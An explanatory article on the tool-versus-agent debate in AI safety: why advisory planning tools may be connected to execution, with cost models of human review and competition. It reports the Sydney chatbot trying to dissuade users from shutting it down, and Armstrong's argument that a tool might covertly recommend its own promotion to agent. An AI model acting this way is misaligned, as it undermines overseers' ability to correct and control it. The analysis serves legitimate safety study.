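# Economic Pressure for Planning Tools to Execute Their Own Recommendations

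## What is a planning tool, and why was it expected to be safer than an agent?

A planning tool is a computer system that works out a course of action and shows it to a person, who decides whether to carry it out. Examples include a route planner and a program that drafts a treatment schedule for a doctor to accept or reject. Some people who worry about very capable artificial intelligence have hoped to get most of its benefits from such tools while humans make every decision and take every action. Critics reply that these tools will not stay advisory, because checking recommendations is slow and expensive, and whoever stops checking gains an advantage.

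An agent chooses actions and carries them out itself. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The questions may be about anything. An oracle that answers with plans is a planning oracle, which is effectively a planning tool. In the execution step, a person or a program carries out the recommended action. Human review is a person's check of the recommendation before that step.

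### One calculation, two endings

The best-known account of the difference between tools and agents came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his three main objections was that it had ignored the possibility of building AI as a tool.

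He described both kinds of system as two-step programs that first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also give high values of P.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore the advice.

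He had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a supporter of the institute. In the emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) there is a short sketch of the program, which makes the two steps more exact. It first turns the user's request into a scoring function U. It then goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from the data D, scores that outcome, and keeps the action with the highest score so far. If f(a, D) stands for the predicted outcome of action a, the result is

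a\* = the action a for which U(f(a, D)) is largest.

The last line of the sketch reports a\* in a display that breaks the action into parts and shows what to expect at different times. Replacing "report" with "execute" would make the program an agent. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and that function worried Tallinn.

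All of this depends on being able to separate the calculation from whatever comes after it. Karnofsky believed this was possible in nearly all existing software. IBM's question-answering program Watson, for example, spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. He also suspected, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence involves considering actions and scoring them before executing any. He acknowledged that some routes to general AI, such as copying a human brain without understanding how it works, might produce a system whose planning could not be separated from its acting.

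### Why reporting looked safer than acting

Karnofsky concluded that a general AI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one in agent mode. The case for that comes down to three claims:

1. The tool has no means of acting.
2. A person filters out the bad plans.
3. A system that only reports has no reason to deceive.

The simplest claim, and the easiest to verify, is that a planning tool has no means of acting by itself. A bad route does no harm until somebody drives it. An engineer can check a program's connections and permissions to find out whether it can send a payment or open a valve, without understanding how it reasons. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes the hope that if humans approve and execute every action, the AI can do nothing they have not approved, though the essay goes on to argue that competition defeats the scheme.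 Karnofsky did consider that someone might add the missing connection. He told Tallinn that Google Maps does not drive the car unless the car's owner manages to hook the two together, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Stuart Armstrong gave the filter its starkest illustration. In Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering and the calculation turns up two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. The agent carries out the killing. The tool prints the list, and people choose the cure. Armstrong expected a real list to be much longer and perhaps to contain no good plan at all, but even then, he wrote, its readers would have learned something. They could correct the program's grasp of what they meant and run it again, with nobody dead. (He ended up doubtful about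 the approach as a whole, mainly because people would be judging summaries written by the AI.)

An agent that maximises P in the world might score higher by misleading the people who could stop it. A planning tool is instructed to find the action that would maximise P and describe it, but not to bring about a high value of P. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a program wants anything. He therefore saw no reason to expect it to display its results deceptively, though it could misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

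He objected for the same reason when people treated his tool as an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either an agent locked in a box, with its own goals and humans trying to restrain it, or an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful. His tool was supposed to have no goals to restrain or get right. In 2011 he had used the word more loosely, calling his imagined program "a form of Oracle". Broadly defined, an oracle is any AI that only answers questions, whatever goes on inside it, so the term covers both his tool and the boxed agent.

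These claims depend on each other. A tool's inability to act protects nobody if the user carries out every recommendation unread, because the result is the same as if the tool had acted itself. Even a careful user can reject only what the summary reveals, so the user's review is worth little if the summary misleads. Whether the claims hold for very capable systems is disputed. Karnofsky expected a tool to prevent disasters that nobody had chosen, but he never said it would be harmless. He agreed with Tallinn that a powerful tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

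### Edge instantiation

If a household asks for the plan that will use the least gas in January, the best-scoring plan is to switch the boiler off for the whole month. This meets the request by cutting gas use to zero, but the pipes would freeze.

This is called edge instantiation, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute. It means meeting a stated goal with an extreme solution that the goal's author would reject, because that solution scores best. Yudkowsky explains in *Edge instantiation* that a program searching for the highest score is drawn systematically towards the edge of what is possible. The problem therefore goes beyond ambiguous wording, which might lead a program to any of a request's possible meanings, many of them harmless. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximising some features of a solution tends to push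 every unconstrained feature to an extreme value. The household said nothing about room temperature, so nothing kept it from falling as far as it could.

Yudkowsky doubts that a better-written goal is enough to make an agent safe, because each restriction may rule out one extreme solution and leave the agent to find another. He imagines an agent that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the workplace because its score rises with every bucket. When its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other machines to carry the water. The owner then gives full marks for four buckets and nothing for any more, but the agent keeps pouring because this raises the chance that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%. Yudkowsky presents this as a hypothesis about advanced systems, supported by thought experiments.

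Human review is supposed to break the pattern because a reviewer can object to a problem in a plan without having foreseen it. Nobody in the household thought to write "and keep the pipes from freezing", but anyone who reads "switch the boiler off until February" will reject it at once. They add a minimum temperature and ask for a new plan, much as a driver tells Google Maps to avoid a certain road. If an agent controlled the boiler, the household would discover the missing condition only when the pipes burst. Review helps most when the fault is visible in the plan itself, as it is here. Harm is much harder to spot when it comes from the combination of forty steps that each look reasonable.

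### The steps between tool and agent

Karnofsky wrote about tool mode and agent mode as a binary choice, but engineers already had a finer division. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation, from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything. Later authors mostly use a condensed version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). The paraphrase below adds what happens when the person does not respond.

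| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Shows the full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Acts if approved | No action |
| 6 | Acts unless vetoed within a limited time | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, and then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
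| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Acts entirely on its own, ignoring the person | The action has already happened |

Planning tools sit at levels 2 to 4. At level 5 the computer can carry out a plan once a person approves it, so it is no longer safe by virtue of having no means of acting. At level 6 a person can still veto a plan, but a plan that nobody reviews goes ahead. How much protection the veto gives depends on how long the person has to use it. In the condensed table, the person has a "restricted time to veto", whereas in the 1978 wording, reproduced in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". From level 7 upwards, the person can only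 repair damage after it happens.

Ordinary software already occupies these middle levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of programs that share data analysis with their users, found five of the ten levels in use. One of the programs groups documents by topic. It proposes merging or splitting groups, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change itself if the user accepts. The most automated systems in the survey acted and then informed the user, though the survey found fewer examples at the higher levels.

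Some criticisms of the scale matter for planning tools. As Johnson and colleagues point out, Sheridan and Verplank's original title limited their table to "a single elemental decisive step", but later users applied it to whole systems. One product can search for data at level 7 and propose purchases at level 4, and a single number for the product would hide the difference. Johnson and colleagues also question whether a low level always leaves the human in charge. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of learning what they are, much of the power lies in the filtering. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single scale because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. He would measure the two separately and design for high levels of both.

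Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing the action. They proposed that designers choose a degree of automation for each stage, rather than one for the whole system. In these terms, a planning tool is highly automated in selecting actions and not at all in implementing them, which is close to Karnofsky's distinction between calculating and executing.

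Karnofsky expected some movement up the scale. Critics had told him that a tool would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a way of acting. He answered, in the part of his essay reposted by a reader as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that the tool could work from a fixed data set and recommend collecting more when that would help. He added that its programmers might let it skip particular steps of human review once experience in that domain had shown that those steps worked as intended. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* recognised this process from his own job. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. He wrote that he still got surprises, although long experience and many errors had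 taught him to do this without wrecking things.

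## What is the argument that planning tools will be made to act?

The argument that planning tools will not stay advisory is based on pressure from rivals, which the system administrator did not face when he let his programs act once they answered reliably. If two firms use the same tool and one stops waiting for a person to approve each plan, that firm moves sooner and pays fewer reviewers, so the other has a reason to copy it. An early version of this argument appears in the 2011 emails in which Karnofsky explained his idea to Tallinn.

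### The master program

In May 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn were discussing an oracle, a system that only reports, which could improve itself but for some reason did not. Tallinn called this arrangement inherently unstable in an email on 13 May. He argued that somebody only had to connect a "trivial" master program to the oracle, on purpose or through a bug, and the two together would be a powerful optimiser.

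The master program is a loop that takes the place of the human. In the notation of Karnofsky's sketch, where the planner looks for the action a\* with the highest score U(f(a, D)), the loop would run as follows:

1. Collect the latest data D.
2. Ask the planner for a\*.
3. Carry out a\*.
4. Return to step 1.

The planner already does step 2, the hard part, so Tallinn could call the rest trivial. He imagined a master program that repeatedly queries the oracle about which packets of data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. The oracle still only answers queries, but people make no decisions after setting the goal.

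Karnofsky mostly agreed. When Tallinn asked whether adding the loop would be trivial, he answered "Probably though not definitely." He thought a program that could only send packets might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human, although a very intelligent one would probably find a way. This reservation matters more for ordinary tools. A program that recommends share trades needs only a connection to an exchange to make them itself, but one that recommends a merger would need two boards and their lawyers to agree.

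Tallinn raised competition in an email on 25 May, asking Karnofsky to imagine several groups, each running its own AI of this kind. He thought the groups would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to have the most powerful one. They would try to improve its predictions, sabotage the others, and reduce the time it spent idle, for example while waiting for a human.

### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but did not find it very relevant. He expected the first group with such a system to win, because it could quickly design weapons that would give it control of the world, including any group still building a competitor. In a later email he guessed that a week's head start would be plenty. With that lead, the owner would have time to read the plans before carrying them out.

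He also imagined being a greedy and unethical owner. He wrote that he might let the program repeatedly improve its own predictions, but would have it stop and display the plan once the plan was fast and certain enough. Letting it act on its own would be the last thing he wanted, especially if he had read the institute's warnings. This is a good argument about a single owner far ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't address Tallinn's case, in which several groups have similar systems and each group falls behind while its own system waits.

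Karnofsky's other reply relied on ordinary caution. He wrote on 22 June that people do not connect software to something that acts "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". His remark that no reasonable person would be tempted to hook a car up to Google Maps looks wrong now that engineers have built driverless cars. His general claim may still hold, because he accepted that people would connect planners to actions and only expected them to wait until they were confident it was safe. If he was right, dropping human review is fairly harmless, because people drop it when there is little left for it to catch. But a group afraid of losing a race will probably settle for less confidence than a group with time to spare.

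By 2012 Karnofsky had a name for this objection, the "race for power", and a different answer to it. In the text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that a programmer who released an agent to get ahead of other teams would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed". Such a person would not apply the institute's theories either, since that would slow the project down. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may well be correct, but it gives up much of his 2011 argument, which was that tools would stay tools without enforcement because no sensible person would want otherwise.

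Some readers of the repost thought enforcement was hopeless. One cited trading algorithms, autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers as evidence that people let computers act wherever they are faster or better, and predicted that tools "won't remain mere tools for long". Another claimed that humans always end up building whatever they know to be possible. Someone replied that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting fallout. But as was also noted in the thread, a cobalt bomb requires massive infrastructure and political will, whereas an AI agent might require only the knowledge of how to make one, once computers are powerful enough.

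The emails ended without agreement. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as depending on all of these conditions: the first general AI would be a planning tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. He gave the combination less than a 10% chance based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1% after considering the evidence. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position, though perhaps close enough. He thought their differences had less to do with computer science than with philosophy and "social science-type intuitions", such as how people would be likely to use a given sort of AI.

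### Software that never asks

Karnofsky had supported his forecast by saying he believed that nearly all existing software makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, recommended looking for counterexamples and found many. A computer reallocates memory without asking its user, and a car changes its fuel mix and applies stability control without consulting the driver. Factory robots move things themselves instead of telling a human worker what to move. Trading programs execute orders in microseconds. Yudkowsky argued that such software is easy to overlook because people notice the software that communicates with them, and even in that software only a small part does the communicating.

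He saw all of these as results of one trade-off between the cost of human advice and its benefit. He thought that, more often than not, the advice costs too much or adds too little. The exceptions are mainly in areas where people can still do something the program can't, so on this view people keep their role only as long as the program lacks that ability. In some theorem-proving systems, for instance, a human suggests the route to a proof and the program follows it.

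As a reply to "practically all software is a tool", this is convincing. It is weaker as a forecast about planning tools. A computer reallocates memory constantly, any single reallocation hardly matters, and nobody could keep up with the requests for approval. A plan to close a factory comes up once, and a week spent reading it costs little compared with getting it wrong. The same trade-off applies to both and gives opposite answers. Yudkowsky's examples are also compatible with Karnofsky's point about timing, since carmakers can test stability control at length before they sell it. And one side of the trade-off was missing. Yudkowsky said that he had not made much progress in describing precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion. (He had other doubts about planning oracles, to do with how a plan gets explained to its user, but those concern the quality of the review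 and not its price.)

### Gwern's economic case

Gwern Branwen later made the fullest version of the economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a planner takes a second and its human reviewer takes an hour, a faster planner saves less than a second, while removing the reviewer saves an hour. Progress in planning therefore increases the incentive to remove the human. Replacing the human with an AI that is worse in many respects can still be worthwhile if the AI is much cheaper or faster. His example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that kept many people involved in its decisions could not compete.

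The human may also stop improving the results. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were winning games by leaving most of the play to several programs and choosing among their suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, wins increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, that the other side's program could exploit. The human's job has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Chess suits the argument unusually well because every game has an undisputed result, so players could find out when they had become a liability. A hospital that stopped reviewing treatment plans might have to wait years for equally clear evidence.

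The volume of decisions can have a similar effect. Gwern writes that the US Air Force relied on drones so heavily that it struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them, and he saw signs that operational pressure was pushing the overseers to approve decisions without any examination that could lead them to refuse. This can happen without anyone deciding to abolish review, because the number of decisions only has to grow faster than the number of people reviewing them.

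Gwern's broadest claim is that hardly anybody wants advice for its own sake. An investor wants the money from holding the right stock for a few microseconds, not excellent advice on which stock to hold. A driver wants to arrive without driving. So even a user with no competitors has a reason to prefer an agent. The claim fits chores better than decisions that people want to make themselves, such as whom to marry, and many decisions at work fall in between.

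Gwern lists several things that might slow or stop the adoption of agents, including regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters, and the chance that one fault or hacker could disable a whole fleet at once. "But the pressure will always be there," he writes, and he expects people to systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse than tools.

### The premises

The case from Tallinn, Yudkowsky and Gwern can be set out like this:

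1. Anyone with a planning tool can turn it into an agent with little extra work, by connecting its recommendations to something that carries them out.
2. Human review costs time and money, and its share of the total cost grows as planning gets faster and cheaper.
3. As tools improve, there are more and more tasks in which review costs the user more than it saves.
4. Users compete, so those who drop review in such tasks gain on those who keep it.
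5. No law, agreement, liability or habit outweighs that gain for long.

**Conclusion:** users will connect most planning tools to the execution step, so nobody should rely on these tools staying advisory.

Premise 1 is partly true by definition, since Karnofsky's account requires a calculation separate from whatever follows it. How much work it takes to connect the two is an empirical question, and the merger example suggests that it varies a lot.

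The other premises are empirical. Premise 2 can be tested by measuring how long reviewers take and what they are paid. Premise 3 is harder to test, because it depends on how many bad recommendations the reviewers would have stopped and how much harm those would have done. Karnofsky's point about timing also bears on premise 3. His reassurance works best when the people who drop review are the ones who suffer if they drop it too early. A firm whose mistakes harm other people has less reason to be careful than a trading firm that loses its own money.

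Competition is fierce among traders and nearly absent among households choosing when to run the boiler, so premise 4 will be true in some places and false in others. Premise 5 links pressure to outcome. Someone who rejects it can accept the other premises and still hold that review will survive wherever a regulator requires it. Gwern allows for this when he says that regulation may stop the adoption of agents.

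The premises don't require an AI to have its own goals or be smarter than people. A company could apply the same reasoning to a program that orders stationery. The conclusion also doesn't imply that harm will follow, since a tool might be safer acting alone than with a tired human approving its plans.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

People often confuse the economic argument with another from the same essay, which Gwern considered the more important of the two. He argues that a system allowed to act will also become better at thinking, so tools will be worse even at giving advice.

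In its short form, the argument is almost purely logical. An agent can always choose only to report, so it is at least as good as a tool, and it does better wherever acting helps. Gwern says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments.

The practical argument is that a program can learn from fewer tests if it chooses them itself. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a machine part fails. If it can only study parts that someone else tested at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1/ε results to locate the threshold to within a fraction ε of the range. If it chooses the temperatures, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε) results. For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that means about ten tests instead of about a thousand.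 Gwern cites a saving of this order for a toy problem. His best-known example is the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

These are real advantages, but they don't show that anyone will remove human review. Most of the "actions" in Gwern's catalogue take place inside the computer or during training, such as deciding which part of an image to examine, which examples to study or how long to keep calculating. A Go program that learned by playing itself can still display its move and leave a person to place the stone, which makes it a planning tool. The argument is stronger where simulation and old records aren't enough and the system has to try things in the real world, as in testing drugs on patients. Requiring a person to approve each experiment then slows the system's learning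 as well as its work.

YouTube's recommendation system shows how easily the two arguments can be confused. Gwern counts it among the tools that agents have replaced, because YouTube switched from predicting the next video to a method that learns from the later effects of its recommendations. One of the method's developers called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new method chose recommendations better, but viewers still decided what to click, and it didn't replace any human reviewers.

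### Would a tool recommend its own promotion?

*Tools want to become agents*, by Stuart Armstrong, argues that a tool's plans could include turning the tool into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal using the resources they control, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is also one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable. Turning it into an agent that pursues the goal is therefore an excellent plan for almost any goal, and the more intelligent the AI, the better this plan scores. This resembles edge instantiation, in that the user never specified that the tool should remain a tool. Armstrong suggests that the plan might not be open about this. It might be a complicated scheme that makes the AI an agent as a side effect, or it might lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow it so faithfully, that it was effectively an agent.

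A commenter objected that a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop would not create an agent that carries on forever. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" restricts the tool but not the contents of the plan. Another critic expected advanced tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents, and wanted evidence instead of speculation. A defender of the argument replied that it clearly works in a toy example, and that learning how far it extends to real systems would be a much longer project.

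Armstrong's argument depends on a user who misses what the plan would do, or who sees it and approves anyway, but the economic argument applies even to a user who understands the plan perfectly and just doesn't want to read the next one. One of Armstrong's commenters asked how to stop people from giving a tool more agency in small steps that each look sensible at the time. Another described the progression from answering questions to advising to acting as natural in process automation, without mentioning what the software might recommend.

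### Later verdicts on the forecasts

Karnofsky was among the first to revise his forecast. He announced the change on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons at length. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and now thought it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Seeing how such systems reach their results also looked much harder than he had assumed. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. His reasons were technical and did not include competition pushing a tool's owners to let it act.

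By April 2023 chatbots based on large language models were in wide use, and West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked who had been right. The answers differed even on what the chatbots were:

- JP Addison (9 April) judged both sides "fairly wrong". AI had become far more general than the tool camp would have predicted, yet it was "extremely non-agentic". He was surprised, because he had expected a system to need agency to become this capable. That counts against Gwern's claim about intelligence more than against his economics.
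- Habryka (9 April) disputed the description, pointing to users' conversations with the chatbot Sydney in which it had tried to talk them out of shutting it down.
- RobertM (9 April) thought the distinction basically irrelevant to safety, since a system that plans better than humans is dangerous with or without the means to act. He added that if a lab did not supply the means, people on the internet would, and quickly.
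- Daniel Kokotajlo (10 April) thought development was heading by default towards agents, and that it would take coordination to avoid building them. He would count himself very wrong if the leading systems were still "basically autocomplete" in five years, unable to take long series of actions without humans, and nobody had coordinated to slow things down.

Kokotajlo's deadline is April 2028, but AI systems were carrying out long series of actions well before then. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like generative AI so early. But the commenter thought Gwern's prediction seemed to be the one coming true, because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could for the economic value.

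The same explanation appears in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote. According to the supplement, AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and cites similar announcements from Microsoft and Google. It also gives a technical cause: systems trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents.

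Yudkowsky took part in the dispute and is not a neutral judge of it, but the announcements are on record and support Gwern's view of what customers want. They are weaker evidence that customers have stopped reviewing agents' actions. A company can sell an agent that asks for permission before every action, but the buyer decides whether anyone reads the requests.

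## When does it pay to drop human review?

To decide whether anyone should read an agent's requests, a buyer can compare the cost of reading them with the losses that reading prevents. Yudkowsky largely didn't explain the value of a person's approval, but a short formula can estimate it for a single action.

### The review inequality

Suppose a planning tool recommends an action and a person can check it before the execution step. The quantities that matter are:

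- p, the probability that the recommendation is wrong
- c, the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops
- L, the loss when a wrong recommendation goes ahead
- r, the cost of the reviewer's time
- d, the cost of the delay

Without review, the average loss per action is p × L. The reviewer prevents a fraction c of that, so review pays when

p × c × L > r + d.

Suppose a tool is wrong 1% of the time, its reviewer catches 90% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $2,000. Review then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $18 per action. If review costs $5 per action and the delay costs nothing, the user gains $13 per action by keeping it.

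Now suppose the tool improves until it is wrong only 0.1% of the time, while the reviewer's catch rate drops to 13.6%. Paid testers stopped that share of dangerous commands in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Review is then worth about 27 cents per action, so a user who pays $5 for it loses $4.73 each time. Either change alone would also make review worth less than $5. It would be worth $1.80 if only the error rate fell, and $2.72 if only the catch rate fell.

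These changes have very different effects on safety. If the tool errs a tenth as often, average losses fall from $20 to $2 an action, even without review. If only the reviewer gets worse, unreviewed actions still lose $20 on average, and review would only reduce that to $17.28. Dropping such a reviewer saves the user money and leaves the actions about as dangerous as they were. The inequality only compares review with no review, so the user can't use it to decide whether to find a better reviewer or keep the task away from the tool.

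Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a closely related rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If q is the probability that the software is right and h is the probability that an error remains after review, then review has the lower expected cost exactly when

q < 1 − h − r/L.

An advantage of Lonkar's version is that h can include mistakes the reviewer adds. If the software gets 0.1% of entries wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors but spoils 0.2% of the correct entries, about 0.21% of entries are wrong after the review. That is about twice as many as before, so the review does harm even if it is free. The chess players who lost games by misclicking were in this position.

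### Reviewing some actions and not others

Factories have long faced the same choice about whether to inspect the parts they buy. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule that it is cheapest to inspect either every part or none. Inspecting every part is cheaper if the defective fraction is greater than the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. This is the review inequality with a perfect catch rate and no delay. Under Deming's assumptions, inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper, because he treats all parts as alike, so if inspecting one saves money, inspecting the rest does too.

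Recommendations usually differ in how likely they are to be wrong. For example, a tool might recommend 1,000 actions, of which 900 are routine with a 0.1% error rate and 100 are unusual with a 5% error rate. If reviewers catch 90% of errors and each missed error costs $2,000, checking a routine action saves an average of $1.80 and checking an unusual one saves $90. At $5 a check, reviewing everything gains the user a net $5,620, while reviewing only the unusual actions gains $8,500. A sensible user would therefore review only the unusual tenth of the actions, which would put the system between the planning tool that people hoped for and the agent that critics predicted.

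Lonkar proposes sorting actions this way by the software's confidence, with a person checking everything below a threshold. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) instead selects which parts of a single decision to send to a human. In its example of scoring a scientific manuscript, an AI rates ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence, and people evaluate only some of them. Both schemes depend on knowing where errors are likely. If a tool assigns high confidence to its worst recommendations, they bypass review.

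### Amdahl's law in numbers

So far this section has not counted the delay that review causes. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes of machine work and then 20 minutes of review, so review takes 25% of the total time. If the machine becomes ten times faster, its work takes 6 minutes and review still takes 20, which is now 77% of the total. Dropping review would then cut the job from 26 minutes to 6, making it more than four times as fast. Before the improvement, dropping review would have cut the job from 80 minutes to 60, making it only a third faster.

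With the reviewer in place, the tenfold improvement in the machine speeds up the whole job only about threefold, and no improvement to the machine could speed it up more than fourfold. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a more extreme example, a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in its decisions. However fast the program becomes, it can't trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

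Dropping review saves the same 20 minutes before and after the improvement, but those minutes matter more afterward because the machine can do more work in them. If the machine sits idle during the review and each job earns $30, the delay costs $10 a job at the old speed, when the machine could have done a third of another job, and $100 at the new speed, when it could have done more than three. A review that is worth $18 and costs $5 in wages therefore pays at the old speed, when the total cost is $15, but not at the new one, when the total is $105.

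The machine can often start on the next invoice while someone reviews the last one. The firm then mainly needs more reviewers, in this case three or four per machine. Extra reviewers don't help when each step depends on the one before, as when a coding agent has to see the result of one command before choosing the next.

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that an expert needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361, to do a task, but 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's attempt at it. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that this gain would shrink to 1.12 times if an expert reviewed each attempt and redid the work whenever it wasn't good enough, or to 1.39 times if the expert let the model keep trying.

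Much of that lost time went on redoing work, since GPT-5's version beat the human one only 39% of the time. Newer models do better. But even if no attempt ever needed redoing, the 109 minutes of review would hold the gain to about 3.7 times, and review would take up nearly all of the remaining time. (Patwardhan and colleagues expected reviewers to get quicker with practice, which would raise that ceiling.)

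They also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which might justify an $86 review. If one attempt in a hundred would be catastrophic and the reviewer catches 90% of those, the review pays for itself once the average catastrophe costs more than about $9,600.

Dropping review may bring a much smaller gain than these ratios suggest. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who let an automated check review their coding agent's actions ship about 25% more code changes than people who approve each action themselves. Even that may overstate the effect, since people who chose the automated check may already have been more productive.

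### Whose loss counts?

When a firm decides whether to review an action, it will count the losses it expects to bear itself. Suppose an action has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The average damage is $1,000 per action, so even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful actions prevents an average of $136 of damage per review. For society, that benefit far exceeds the $5 the review costs.

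If the firm would go bankrupt after losing $10 million, its own average loss is $1 per action, and the same review saves it about 14 cents. Even a perfect reviewer would save it only $1, less than the $5 a review costs. With the 13.6% reviewer, a $5 review would be worth buying only if the firm could lose at least about $368 million. That is less than 4% of the total damage, so liability rules could change the firm's decision without making it pay for all the damage, provided it had enough money or insurance to cover its share.

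Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach the same result in a more general model. Their firms choose how much to spend on verification (checking what AI agents have done), and each firm bears only a fraction of the harm its agents cause. As that fraction falls, so does spending, which reaches zero when the fraction does. They add that firms also spend too little because each pays the full cost of its own checking, while other firms can use the tools, precedents and knowledge about safety that it produces.

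### Adding a competitor

A firm that loses money on review has even more reason to drop it once a rival has done so. Less obviously, competition can also end review that does pay. Suppose two firms compete for 100 orders, and the original reviewer costs $5 an action and prevents $18 of losses. Each order brings in $60 before the costs of review and errors. After those costs, a firm that reviews keeps $53 on each order and a firm that doesn't keeps $40. The firms split the orders equally if they are equally fast, but if only one drops review, it becomes faster and wins 80 orders.

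| | The rival reviews | The rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm reviews** | $2,650 | $1,060 |
| **The firm doesn't review** | $3,200 | $2,000 |

The firm earns more by dropping review, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both drop it and earn $2,000 each instead of the $2,650 each would earn if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The result depends on how much customers care about speed. If the faster firm won only 60 orders, it would earn $2,400, and neither firm would want to drop review first. With these margins, dropping review first pays only if it brings in more than about two-thirds of the orders.

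Competition can also mislead when losses are rare. Suppose one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong and costs $100,000. With a 90% catch rate, review prevents an average of $9 in losses per recommendation and still costs $5. But a firm that makes 1,000 decisions a year will go ten years between errors on average. For most of that time, a firm without reviewers will look better run than a rival that keeps them, and the rival may go out of business before an error shows that review was worth its cost.

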